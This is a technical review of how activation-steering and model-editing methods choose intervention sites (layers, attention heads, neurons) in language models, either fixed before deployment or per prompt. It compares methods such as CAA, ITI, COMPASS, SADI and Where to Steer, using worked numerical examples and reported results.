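# Fixed and input-dependent selection of intervention sites in neural networks

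## What does it mean to choose an intervention site, in advance or online?

Developers can change the behaviour of a trained neural network without retraining it by altering a small part of its internal computation. Two families of methods do this for language models, the networks that produce text. Activation steering adds numbers to the network's internal state while it runs, for instance to make it refuse a kind of request or write less toxic text. Model editing changes what the network has stored, typically a single fact, such as who holds a public office. The intervention site is the place where either kind of method acts. It may be a layer of the network, an attention head, a neuron, a position in the text or an entry in an added memory.

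Under static selection, developers choose the intervention sites before deployment and use them for every input. Under online selection, the system chooses them while the network runs, based on the prompt or the network's current state. Online selection can adapt to differences between inputs, but it requires extra computation and can choose poor sites. Whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks mostly has to be determined by experiment.

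### The parts of a transformer

Most of today's leading language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and uses these scores to pick the next token. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the process. Each run through the stack is called a forward pass.

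The vector that a layer holds for one token is a hidden state. A layer adds to this state and does not replace it, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out in their survey of methods for changing models from the inside:

next state = current state + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Because of this additive structure, a vector added at layer 15 carries forward to all later layers, where it can affect every component.

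Attention heads carry information between tokens. Each head scores how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one, then adds a transformed mixture of their states to the current state. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network) treats each token separately. It compares the state with many learned patterns, and each pattern that matches adds a vector to the state. Zhang and colleagues call a pattern and its vector a "neuron", while *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a single coordinate of the hidden state. Here, "neuron" means a coordinate, and "MLP neuron" means a pattern and its vector.

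Even a small model has many possible intervention sites. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons, and its hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Across all layers, that gives 1,024 heads and 131,072 hidden-state coordinates for every token. The coordinates in a single layer have 2^4096 subsets. Nobody can try every subset, so every selector, static or online, relies on some shortcut for guessing which ones matter.

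### Steering and editing

The usual recipe for steering has three steps, which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, describe. First, researchers run the model on examples of the behaviour they want and of the behaviour they want to avoid, and record the hidden states at some layer. Often they simply subtract the average state of the unwanted examples from the average state of the wanted ones, and the difference is the steering vector v. Next, during generation, the method adds v to the hidden state h at the chosen layer:

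h′ = h + α · v

The number α sets the steering strength. The model then finishes its computation from the altered state. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change, so its original behavior returns as soon as the steering stops.

Editing aims at a lasting change. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) describes an edit as a triple consisting of an input, the answer the model currently prefers, and the answer it should prefer from now on. One method computes a small change to the weights and applies it only to selected parts of the network. Zhang and colleagues represent this selection with a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which weights may change. Another method leaves the original weights alone and adds a memory. In *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025), the memory is an extra layer of weights that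 starts at zero beside an existing layer. Each edit goes into a different part of the memory, which becomes active only for prompts that resemble a stored edit. An editor with a memory therefore selects where to act both when it writes an edit and each time a query arrives.

### Whether, where, in which direction and how strongly

Choosing a site is only one of four decisions in an intervention, and work on "adaptive" steering may mean any of them.

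In CAST, a method by Lee and colleagues, whether to intervene depends on the prompt. CAST compares the hidden state with a vector that represents a class of prompts, such as hate speech, and adds a separate refusal vector only if the match is close enough. The layers stay the same for every prompt. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) varies the layer instead, using a small predictor to choose where to add the vector for each prompt.

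The direction of a steering vector is also a separate choice from the site. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from different source texts and from different positions in them, then searched the same layers and strengths for each vector. On average across three models, steering succeeded 47.6% of the time with vectors from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, and 19.8% of the time with vectors averaged over the tokens of finished answers that display it. A difference that large could easily hide the effect of a better layer, so an experiment on sites has to hold the source of the vector constant.

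The strength of an intervention can also vary by token. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) found that an ordinary written instruction changes a model's activations a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Popular steering methods do not reproduce this pattern. The paper's method uses the activations to estimate a separate strength for each token.

A method can depend on the input in one respect and be fixed in the other three. If CAST beats plain steering, the result supports making the decision to steer depend on the input, but it isn't evidence that the layer should too. Whether to steer and where to steer become less distinct when a method decides token by token, because the token position is part of the site. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) isolates this case by comparing methods that share one steering direction, one layer and one strength per steered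 token, and differ only in which tokens they steer.

### Before deployment, once per prompt, once per token

Researchers choose a static site by searching on example data. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues tried every layer on validation questions, then used layer 13 of Llama-2-7b-Chat for all further inputs.

A selector that runs once per prompt uses the whole question to choose a site, which then stays fixed for the answer. This suits differences between topics or phrasings, but the selector cannot respond if the answer changes partway through, for example when a harmless story turns abusive. Responding to such changes requires a new choice at every generated token. CAST, as Lee and colleagues built it, falls between the two because its condition can trigger on the prompt or on generated text, but the steering then stays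 on for all later forward passes.

A selector that chooses later can use more information, but never all the information that might help. A rule that acts at layer 16 cannot use the model's probabilities for the next token, because those are computed only after the last layer has run. The rules in *Right Token, Right Time* that depend on the model's uncertainty therefore use the probabilities from the previous step. Similarly, if a hidden state at layer 20 shows that layer 8 would have been the better site, intervening there means running part of the network again, because layer 8 has already run. Gadgil and colleagues avoid this by first computing a representation of the prompt and then using it to choose the layer.

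### A general update rule

One formula covers most of these methods:

h′ = h + α · g(h) · (m(h) ⊙ v)

Here, h is the hidden state before the intervention and h′ is the state after it. The vector v is the direction of the intervention, and α is its overall strength. The gate g(h) is a single number that scales the whole intervention, from off at 0 to fully on at 1. The mask m(h) has one entry, 0 or 1, for each neuron, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a zero in the mask leaves that neuron unchanged.

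If the choice of neurons is static, m is constant, with the same zeros and ones for every h, though the gate may still vary. Fereidouni and colleagues use the full formula in GAPS and note that a mask of all ones turns it into CAST-style steering, and that setting the gate to 1 as well gives plain steering. The formula also covers the choice of layer if each layer has its own mask. Steering only at layer 15 then means that every other layer's mask is all zeros, and a method that picks the layer for each prompt changes which mask is non-zero.

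For example, suppose four neurons have h = (3, 1, 0, 2), v = (−2, 0, −2, −1), α = 1 and g = 1, and high values on neurons 1 and 3 go with an unwanted behaviour. Dense steering adds the whole vector, so it also changes neuron 4, which has little to do with the behaviour. A fixed mask on neurons 1 and 3 leaves neuron 4 unchanged. An online mask starts from the same two neurons but skips neuron 3 at this token because its value is already low.

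| Method | Mask | New state h′ | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense steering | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, −2, 1) | 3.00 |
| Fixed mask | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, −2, 2) | 2.83 |
| Online mask | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 2) | 2.00 |

All three lower neuron 1 from 3 to 1. Suppose the next token has the state (0, 1, 3, 2). The fixed mask produces (−2, 1, 1, 2), lowering neuron 1 again although it was already low. The online mask switches to neuron 3 and produces (0, 1, 1, 2).

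The online mask leaves a neuron alone when it is already in the range where it belongs. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that driving such a neuron further does nothing more for the behaviour and moves the hidden state away from the values it normally takes. If they are right, the online mask achieves the same effect as the fixed mask with less damage. But it has to check neurons at every token, which takes extra computation, and the check can be wrong. For example, a value of 0 on neuron 3 may not be low enough for a particular prompt, in which case the online mask leaves in place unwanted behaviour that the fixed mask would have suppressed. GAPS judges each neuron by fitting two bell curves to example activations, one for wanted and one for unwanted text, so its decisions are only as reliable as those curves.

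### Measures of success and damage

Steerability measures how well a steering vector works. Tan and colleagues give the model questions with two possible answers, one that fits the target behaviour and one that does not, and subtract the logit of the other answer from the logit of the fitting one. They repeat this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. A slope of 2 means each extra unit of strength raises the preference for the target answer by 2 logits, and a negative slope means the preference falls as strength increases. The slope can describe a whole dataset or a single input, and Gadgil and colleagues also report the share of inputs whose slope is positive.

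On several of Tan and colleagues' datasets, almost half the inputs had a negative slope. Part of the variation depended on whether the target answer was labeled A or B, so the fixed layer may not be the cause. Steerability also measures preference between two short answers, so a model with a high score may still write poor text.

For the quality of text, researchers often use perplexity. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token of a text, given the tokens before it:

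perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token | earlier tokens))

A model with a perplexity of 16 is about as uncertain, on average, as one that assigns equal probability to 16 tokens. If steering raises perplexity on ordinary text, it has made the model worse at predicting text unrelated to the target.

Capability cost is the wider term for losses of fluency or of accuracy on other tasks. Fereidouni and colleagues measure it by perplexity on Wikipedia sentences and by the probability that the model gives to correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) subtract the steered model's score from the unsteered model's on a longer list of tests, including mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. On two Gemma-2 models, the damage generally grew with the steering effect. Any activation-steering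 method they tested that beat a written prompt on the target behaviour also did more damage overall. Every single-site method in that comparison acted at layer 20, so the experiment does not show how much a better choice of layer would have helped.

The intervention budget is the share of tokens or neurons that a method may alter. If methods have different budgets, one can look more precise merely because it alters less. An oracle selector is a hypothetical selector that always finds the best site for each input, so it gives an upper bound on what any real selector could gain.

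Wang and colleagues illustrate the three standard criteria for edits with the question "Where was the last Summer Olympics held?" Reliability means that the edited model gives the new answer to that question. Generalization means that it also gives the new answer to a rewording, such as "Which city held the last Summer Olympics?" Locality means that its answers to unrelated questions don't change. An editor that stores the exact wording and responds only to that will do well on reliability and locality but badly on generalization.

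The scoring rule can also change how editors rank. Pohl and colleagues tested four editors on invented facts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. MEMIT, which changes weights in selected layers, came first (0.866) when editors were scored only on whether the new answer had become more likely than the old one, but last (0.312) when they were scored on the share of the new answer's tokens that the model ranked first.

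## How do steering methods choose fixed sites?

The most direct way to choose a fixed site is to steer at every candidate and keep the one that works best. This is practical for single layers, because a model has only a few dozen of them. For attention heads and combinations of layers, researchers instead score each site on example data and keep those with the highest scores. These methods differ mainly in what the score measures.

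### Trying every layer

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), which relies on a layer sweep. The method starts with multiple-choice questions that have two answers, one of which displays a behaviour such as refusal. Researchers append each answer's letter in turn, record the hidden states at that letter and build a steering vector for every layer by the usual subtraction. They then steer at one layer at a time, with strengths of −1 and 1, and measure how much the probability of the target answer changes on 50 other questions.

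Steering worked best at or near layer 13 in Llama 2 7B Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. Panickssery and colleagues also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions and found that examples with and without a behaviour begin to form separate clusters about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7B model, the clusters appear abruptly at layer 10, three layers before the best layer for steering. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) extended the layer sweep to the 70B model.

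The reported effects come from the same 50 questions used to choose the layer, so the figures for that layer are probably slightly too high. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their layer on separate validation questions. The peak is unlikely to be due to chance in the sample of 50 questions, since it occurred at nearly the same layer for all seven behaviours.

A sweep of 32 layers at two strengths requires 3,200 short answers per behaviour. Testing every set of three layers would involve 4,960 combinations, and there are about 3 × 10^19 ways to choose 8 heads out of 1,024.

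### Ranking heads and neurons

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), or ITI, avoids the search by ranking heads with probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from one head's output whether an answer is true or false. ITI splits its labelled answers 4 to 1, trains one linear probe per head on the larger part and measures its accuracy on the rest. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy, while many others did no better than chance. ITI keeps the top heads and, during generation, shifts each head's output along its own "truthful" direction. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, on the reasoning that a more accurate probe leads to a better choice of heads.

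The same idea works for single neurons. AurA, a method from 2024, ranks neurons by how well their values separate two sets of examples. The usual measure of separation is the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen example from the first set scores higher than one from the second. Suppose a neuron has the values 5, 4 and 2 on three toxic texts and 3, 1 and 0 on three harmless ones. The toxic text has the higher value in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.89. A neuron that doesn't separate the two sets would score about 0.5. GAPS similarly screens neurons offline, with what it calls a static gate, before making any per-token decisions.

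Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *REAL* that linear probes pick the wrong heads because a head's output mixes several functions. REAL trains a separate compression network for each head. The network cuts the head's output into segments and replaces each segment with the nearest entry in a small learned codebook. Its training also pulls examples with the same label together. Two more small networks learn which code sequences are typical of truthful and of untruthful answers. The head's score for an answer is the log-ratio of these two networks' probabilities. REAL ranks heads by the ROC-AUC of these scores on validation answers.

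On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, REAL steered the top 48 heads with the same type of vector as ITI. Zhan and colleagues report an average relative gain of 20% over ITI, but ITI was sometimes a weak baseline. The largest gain, 81.5%, was on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where ITI lowered the share of questions with the true answer ranked first from 40.21% without steering to 24.48%. REAL raised it to 44.43%, a relative gain of about 10% over no steering.

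REAL also scales the steering strength at each head by that head's score, so the main comparison mixes the choice of heads with the choice of strength. An ablation on Llama2-7B-Chat separates the two effects. Each method steered 48 heads, and Zhan and colleagues varied the overall strength. At its best setting, ITI scored 35.15%, while REAL's heads scored 38.14% with equal strengths and 42.84% with scaled strengths. Better heads account for about 3 points of the gain and scaling for nearly 5. Steering all 1,024 heads equally lowered the score to 17.82%, compared with 28.52% for the unsteered model.

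Training takes about 50 seconds per head, or some 14 hours for 1,024 heads one after another, although heads can train in parallel.

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) selects layers with a threshold instead of a ranking. The method computes a mean-difference vector for each layer and uses it to classify whether a hidden state comes from a prompt that shows the behaviour. It steers only at layers where this classifier's F1 score exceeds 0.7, so the number of steered layers can differ between behaviours. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that show the behaviour) and recall (the share of examples showing the behaviour that are flagged). In tests on Gemma-2-2B, performance began to fall once the threshold passed about 0.8, which Vogels and colleagues attribute to too little steering.

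The method chooses layers using F1 scores measured on the same data that produced the vector, so some layers may pass by fitting quirks of those examples. The list of layers is fixed, but the steering strength adapts to each token and is as high as it can be while keeping the hidden state within the normal range for the target behaviour.

### Why a readable site may not be a steerable one

Probe accuracy, ROC-AUC and F1 measure how well activations at a site predict the behaviour, but steering requires that changing those activations alters the output. Suppose a head writes two numbers into the hidden state. The first is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, but later layers use only the second. A probe on this head would classify statements perfectly, yet adding to the first number would not change the output.

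Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, build their selector around this difference. They ask a model mathematics problems with a prompt that demands a direct answer, grade the answers and record every head's output at the last token of the prompt. For each head, θ is the direction from the average output on failed problems to the average on solved ones, scaled to length 1, and σ is the typical spread of outputs along it. The score is then

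s = u · δ, with δ = W_O σθ and u = W_Uᵀ(p₊ − p₋)

The matrix W_O maps the head's output into the hidden state, so δ is what one unit of steering at that head would add there. The vectors p₊ and p₋ hold the frequencies of each possible first token in correct and incorrect answers. For one model, correct answers tended to begin with "To" and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. The matrix W_U turns the final hidden state into logits, and its transpose converts the difference between p₊ and p₋ into a direction u in the hidden state. A head scores highly if steering it would directly favour first tokens that are more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones.

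This score is an estimate made without testing each head. It doesn't account for how later layers change the added vector, so scores from different depths are hard to compare. COMPASS therefore first chooses a narrow band of layers with high total scores, which lies near the end of the network, and then takes the eight highest-scoring heads within it.

COMPASS raised accuracy in all nine pairings of three models and three mathematics tests, while ITI lowered it in eight. On the competition problems of MATH-500, for example, Qwen3-4B scored 55.2% without steering, 30.6% with ITI and 77.8% with COMPASS. The two methods also derive their steering directions differently, so the gap isn't due only to the choice of sites.

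A comparison with random heads gives cleaner evidence. On MATH-500, steering the selected heads raised accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%. Steering random heads from the same layers, along their own correctness directions and at the same strength, raised it only to 41.1%. Almost all of the gain therefore depended on which heads were steered, although the gain was only about 4 points. The setting also favours the method, because the prompt tells the model not to show its working and steering makes it begin a short derivation anyway, so a small push on the first token can change the entire answer. It is less clear that a score based on first tokens would find the right heads for a behaviour such as politeness, which can appear anywhere in a text. Causal tracing, a technique for locating facts before editing them, likewise looks for effects on the output.

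### Fixed sites with changing strength

SADI, short for Semantics-Adaptive Dynamic Intervention, lies on the boundary between static and adaptive methods. Wang, Yang and Peng (2024), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, describe three steps:

1. Run the model on questions with a correct and an incorrect answer attached, and subtract the second set of activations from the first.
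2. Average the differences over all questions. Give the K elements with the largest differences a 1 in the mask M, and all others a 0.
3. For each new input, read the current activations A and change them to A′ = A + δ(A ⊙ M).

δ sets the steering strength. If δ is 0.5, an activation of 4 at a masked element becomes 6, an activation of −2 becomes −3, and an activation of 0 stays at 0. The title uses "dynamic" because the added vector is different for every input. The mask comes from the first two steps and stays the same for every input, so the sites are fixed.

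SADI can steer attention heads, coordinates of the hidden state or MLP neurons. Averaged over seven multiple-choice tests, Llama2-7B-Chat scored 64.85% without steering, 67.72% with ITI, 68.42% with CAA and 70.08% with SADI on heads. With SADI on hidden-state coordinates (66.14%) or MLP neurons (67.24%), it scored lower than with ITI or CAA.

The hidden-state version also shows that a higher multiple-choice score doesn't guarantee better written answers. On TruthfulQA, it raised the share of questions with the true answer ranked first from 33.41% to 67.07%, but when the model wrote its own answers, a combined score for truth and informativeness fell from 66.50% to 25.38%. The head version raised the combined score from 66.50% to 76.58%.

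Wang, Yang and Peng also tested the mask and the changing vector separately, using the head version. One variant keeps the changing vector but picks the K elements at random. Another keeps the mask but adds the same average difference for every input.

| Test | No steering | SADI | Random sites | Fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 70.80 | 78.80 | 72.40 | 71.20 |
| StoryCloze | 65.06 | 79.75 | 71.87 | 69.42 |
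| Winogrande | 50.91 | 53.04 | 52.88 | 52.56 |
| SST2 | 88.63 | 92.20 | 91.48 | 91.43 |
| TriviaQA | 41.60 | 44.00 | 42.90 | 41.50 |

Using random sites lowered the average score by 3.3 points, and using the fixed vector lowered it by 4.3. Most of each drop came from COPA and StoryCloze, two tests of everyday reasoning. The choice of heads made almost no difference on Winogrande. SADI's results therefore support adapting the size of the change to the input and choosing heads carefully, but the experiments did not test whether the heads should vary between inputs.

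### Choosing several layers

A score computed on the unsteered model may become inaccurate once steering begins. If a method adds a vector at layer 10, layers 11 and above receive different hidden states from the ones they received when researchers measured them. The steering vectors computed for those later layers may then be out of date too.

TopoSteer (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) takes pairs of examples, with and without a behaviour, and computes the difference between their hidden states at each layer. It treats each difference as a point and measures the total length of the shortest network of lines that connects all the points. It ranks layers higher when this network is long, which means that the differences vary widely between pairs. LayerNavigator, an earlier selector, does nearly the opposite and ranks layers higher when the two kinds of example separate cleanly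 and the differences point the same way.

In the simultaneous regime, TopoSteer scores all layers once and steers the top K together. In the sequential regime, it steers at the best layer, runs the examples through the steered model, and recomputes the vectors and scores before picking the next layer. Choosing three layers this way takes three scoring passes instead of one. Both regimes produce a fixed list of layers before deployment.

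The comparison covered five models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and six personality traits, with two or three steered layers. Recomputing the scores did not help. With TopoSteer's main score, the sequential regime gave a lower probability of the target answer in 8 of 10 cases, by 0.4 percentage points on average over all ten. With LayerNavigator, it gave a higher probability in 6 of 10, but the average difference was only about 0.1 points. The old scores may have been good enough at this steering strength, or neither method's score may predict steering well enough for an update to matter.

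Some evidence supports the second explanation. In the simultaneous regime, TopoSteer's main score beat LayerNavigator in 7 of 15 comparisons, lost in 7 and tied in one. Nguyen and colleagues count 10 wins, which requires taking the better of two TopoSteer variants each time. With a single steered layer in the 7B and 32B Qwen models, even random selection came within 0.3 points of TopoSteer. But the choice of layers can matter a great deal in a particular case. When steering Qwen2.5-3B towards conscientiousness, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.58%, while a TopoSteer variant chose layers 33 to 35 and reached 84.86%.

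### What a fixed site offers

A fixed selection is a short list of sites that other people can examine. Dutta and colleagues, for example, steered fewer and fewer of their eight heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Accuracy was 83.7% with all eight heads, 75.1% with one, and 65.0% without steering. Reversing the direction at the same heads lowered accuracy to 46.8%. Such tests would be hard to interpret for an online selector without a separate analysis of which sites it picked for each input.

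Fixed sites also let developers test the exact intervention they will deploy. Without refitting, the heads, directions and strength that COMPASS chose on GSM8K raised Qwen3-4B's score from 65.6% to 80.4% on GSM-Plus, which contains altered versions of the GSM8K problems. Anyone with the model and those settings can repeat the measurement. The intervention may still work badly on a new kind of prompt, but it will act at the same sites that developers tested.

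If the steering strength is fixed, each COMPASS head adds the same vector to the hidden state every time, so developers can sum the vectors for all selected heads in a layer beforehand. Steering that layer at run time then takes one vector addition per token, without running a probe or choosing a site.

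## Does the best layer differ between prompts, and can it be predicted?

A layer sweep finds the layer that works best on average, but another layer might work better for some prompts. The benefit of choosing a layer for each prompt depends on how much the best layer varies between prompts and whether a selector can predict it before the model answers.

### The value of adaptation

Let u(x, s) be the effect of steering prompt x at site s, for example its steerability. The most that adaptation can gain is the average effect of the oracle, which uses the best site for each prompt, minus that of the best fixed site:

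V = E[max over s of u(x, s)] − max over s of E[u(x, s)]

E stands for the average over prompts. V is never negative, and it is zero if one site is best for every prompt.

Suppose two types of prompt are equally common and there are two layers to choose from:

| Prompt type | Effect at layer 10 | Effect at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The best fixed layer is layer 10, which gives 1.25. The oracle steers type A at layer 10 and type B at layer 20, which gives (2 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.75, so V is 1.75 − 1.25 = 0.5.

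A real selector makes mistakes. If it picks the better layer with probability q for both types, the average score is 2q for type A prompts and q + 0.5 for type B prompts. The overall average is 1.5q + 0.25, which exceeds the 1.25 from steering every prompt at layer 10 only if q is greater than 2/3. A selector that is right 60% of the time averages 1.15, so the developer would do better to always use layer 10.

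That threshold assumes that mistakes are equally common for both types. Choosing the wrong layer lowers the score by 2 points for type A but only 1 for type B. A selector that is right for every type A prompt and 20% of type B prompts is also right 60% of the time, but scores 1.35. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine whether a selector helps.

### Prompts that steering moves the wrong way

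Tan and colleagues (2024) found the negative slopes using one fixed layer per model. On some of their 40 datasets, the slopes formed two separate clusters, one below zero.

The answer format explained part of the variation, but its effect differed between datasets. Steering worked better on one dataset when the target answer was B and on another when it was A, while steering towards "Yes" was generally easier than towards "No". Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias. It persisted even though the examples used to build each steering vector contained equal numbers of every combination of these answers.

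In the same experiments, the best layer was almost the same for many datasets: layer 13 in Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. The best layer could still differ between prompts, because a layer that performs best on average on every dataset can be a poor choice for many individual questions.

A negative slope has at least two possible causes. The chosen layer may be the wrong one, or adding a vector may not work at any layer because of how the model represents the behaviour. Choosing a better layer can help only in the first case. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) leaves the second possibility to future research.

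### How the best layer can depend on the input

Gadgil and colleagues built a tiny model to prove that different inputs can need different layers. Its input is one of four tokens. Layer 1 turns the token into two numbers, and layer 2 replaces any negative number with zero, giving a and b. The score for the target behaviour rises steadily with a. As b increases, the score falls until b reaches 4, stays level until 12 and then rises.

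The usual mean-difference method gives the steering vector (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. The first token starts at (1, −32). Steering at layer 1 gives (2, −38), which layer 2 turns into (2, 0), and the score rises from 1 to 3. Steering at layer 2 gives (2, 4), where b is at the bottom of the dip, and the score falls to 0. The second token starts at (1, 16), beyond the dip. Steering at layer 1 reduces b to 10 and lowers the score, while steering at layer 2 increases b to 20 and raises the score.

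| Token | No steering | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 4 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

If the four tokens are equally common, the best fixed layer scores 2 and the oracle scores 3.5, so V is 1.5. The example depends on the dip. Gadgil and colleagues note that if the score were a linear function of the logits, layer 2 would be best for every token.

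The proof shows that the best layer can vary between prompts, but not how much it varies in real models. To measure that, they used 13 of the datasets that Tan and colleagues had used, each with 1,000 multiple-choice examples, covering behaviours such as narcissism, openness and willingness to accept a new goal. For each prompt, they steered at each layer in turn with CAA vectors and compared the best result with the result at the best fixed layer for that behaviour.

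Choosing the best layer for each prompt raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. On average, the best layer was 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 away in Qwen, which has 40. A layer picked at random would be about 8 layers from Llama's fixed layer (layer 13) and 10 from Qwen's (layer 21). The best layer therefore varies between prompts but tends to lie in the same region as the fixed layer.

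### Predicting the layer from the prompt

The oracle has to try every layer and know which answer is the target. Gadgil and colleagues built a practical selector called W2S, short for Where to Steer, that needs neither once it is trained:

1. Steer each training prompt at every layer, and label the prompt with the layer that gives the highest steerability.
2. Discard layers that were not the best for any training prompt. This leaves about 24 layers in Llama and 35 in Qwen.
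3. Turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The main experiments used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which produces 3,072 numbers.
4. Train a small neural network to predict the label from the embedding.
5. For a new prompt, predict a layer and add that layer's steering vector there.

Each behaviour has its own predictor, trained on 400 prompts and tested on 500 others.

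Gadgil and colleagues combined W2S with CAA's fixed vectors and with Learn to Steer (L2S), which adapts the vector to each prompt. Other researchers developed L2S for models that process images and text. During training, L2S computes an ideal vector for each prompt by subtracting the hidden state after the wrong answer from the hidden state after the right one. A small network learns to predict this vector from the prompt's hidden state, so L2S doesn't need the answers after training.

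| Model and vector | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, W2S | Relative gain | Prompts with a positive slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CAA | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% | 75.4% → 84.6% |
| Llama, L2S | 2.098 | 2.363 | 13% | 89.9% → 91.8% |
| Qwen, CAA | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% | 83.3% → 85.4% |
| Qwen, L2S | 1.888 | 2.071 | 10% | 87.5% → 91.8% |

W2S helped in all four cases, and its gains were larger than the 95% confidence intervals over five runs. But adapting the direction helped more than adapting the layer. In Llama, switching from CAA to L2S at a fixed layer added 0.839, while keeping CAA and switching to W2S added 0.243. In Qwen, the gains were 0.395 and 0.182. For a developer who can adapt only one of the two, the direction is probably the better choice.

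W2S also improved steering on Qwen3-32B, a newer model with 64 layers, where it raised steerability with CAA from 0.229 to 0.985. However, the fixed layer was a very weak baseline, with a positive slope on only 52.4% of prompts. L2S at a fixed layer already reached 0.873, and adding W2S raised it only to 0.982, so the two kinds of adaptation seem to fix largely the same failures on this model.

### Open-ended answers and several layers

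Gadgil and colleagues also tested W2S on TruthfulQA and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that pairs safer and less safe answers to the same question. For these tests they summed the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer, so these scores are not comparable with the multiple-choice scores, though they still measure the model's preference between two given answers.

With L2S in Llama, W2S raised steerability for truthfulness from 0.886 to 3.175, but the share of prompts with a positive slope rose only from 69.1% to 71.1%. Most of the increase must therefore have come from larger effects, not from more prompts moving in the right direction. For safety, W2S raised Llama's average slope from −0.059 to 0.328, but 52.7% of prompts still did not have a positive slope.

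W2S scored lower than the fixed layer in one case, truthfulness with L2S in Qwen, where steerability fell from 2.722 to 2.575, a difference well within the confidence intervals. The truthfulness results with CAA are harder to use because the paper prints the same pair of averages, 0.715 and 0.830, for both Llama and Qwen. The scores for prompts with added instructions differ widely between the two models, so the Qwen entry is probably a copying error.

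Steering did not noticeably damage the models' text. GPT-5.5 rated fluency, repetition and coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, and every average was above 4.5 with and without steering. GPT-5.5 did not rate whether the answers became more truthful or safer.

Steering at more than one predicted layer gave mixed results. On the multiple-choice tests with CAA, using the top two predicted layers raised steerability from 1.502 to 1.746 in Llama and from 1.675 to 2.094 in Qwen. With L2S, adding the second layer roughly halved steerability, from 2.363 to 1.192 in Llama and from 2.071 to 1.146 in Qwen. One possible reason is that L2S predicts vectors for the unsteered model, so the second vector no longer fits once the first has changed the hidden state. But L2S improved with two or three layers on the open-ended tests, so this can't be the whole explanation. Gadgil and colleagues did not compare these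 results with steering at two fixed layers, so some of the gain with CAA may come simply from steering more.

### Why predictors fall short of the oracle

With CAA, W2S gained 19% and 12%, compared with 55% and 86% for the oracle. The gap is partly because the predictors chose the best layer only about 45% of the time on TruthfulQA and 40% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Better information about the prompt helps. On the multiple-choice tests, replacing OpenAI's encoder with BERT, an older open model, cut the gain from 0.243 to 0.156 in Llama and from 0.182 to 0.095 in Qwen.

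There is also little training data. With 400 prompts and 24 to 35 possible layers, a predictor has 11 to 17 examples per layer on average, and some layers have far fewer. For one behaviour, four layers were each best for only one training prompt.

A predictor could improve on the fixed layer without finding the best layer for each prompt. Steering every prompt at its second- or third-best layer also beat the fixed layer on average, while the fourth-best did worse. Gadgil and colleagues therefore simplified the labels by assigning each prompt whichever of its top two or three layers was most often the best across the dataset. The best versions raised CAA's steerability from 1.502 to 1.538 in Llama and from 1.675 to 1.747 in Qwen. These gains are small, so rare labels explain only a little of the shortfall.

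The oracle's score may also include differences that nobody could predict. Suppose all 32 layers are equally good for a prompt, except that its exact wording makes some score slightly higher or lower. If those deviations were independent and normally distributed, the highest score would be about two standard deviations above the average. The oracle's score would include this gain on every prompt, even though there was no general pattern to learn. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so the real gain would be smaller.

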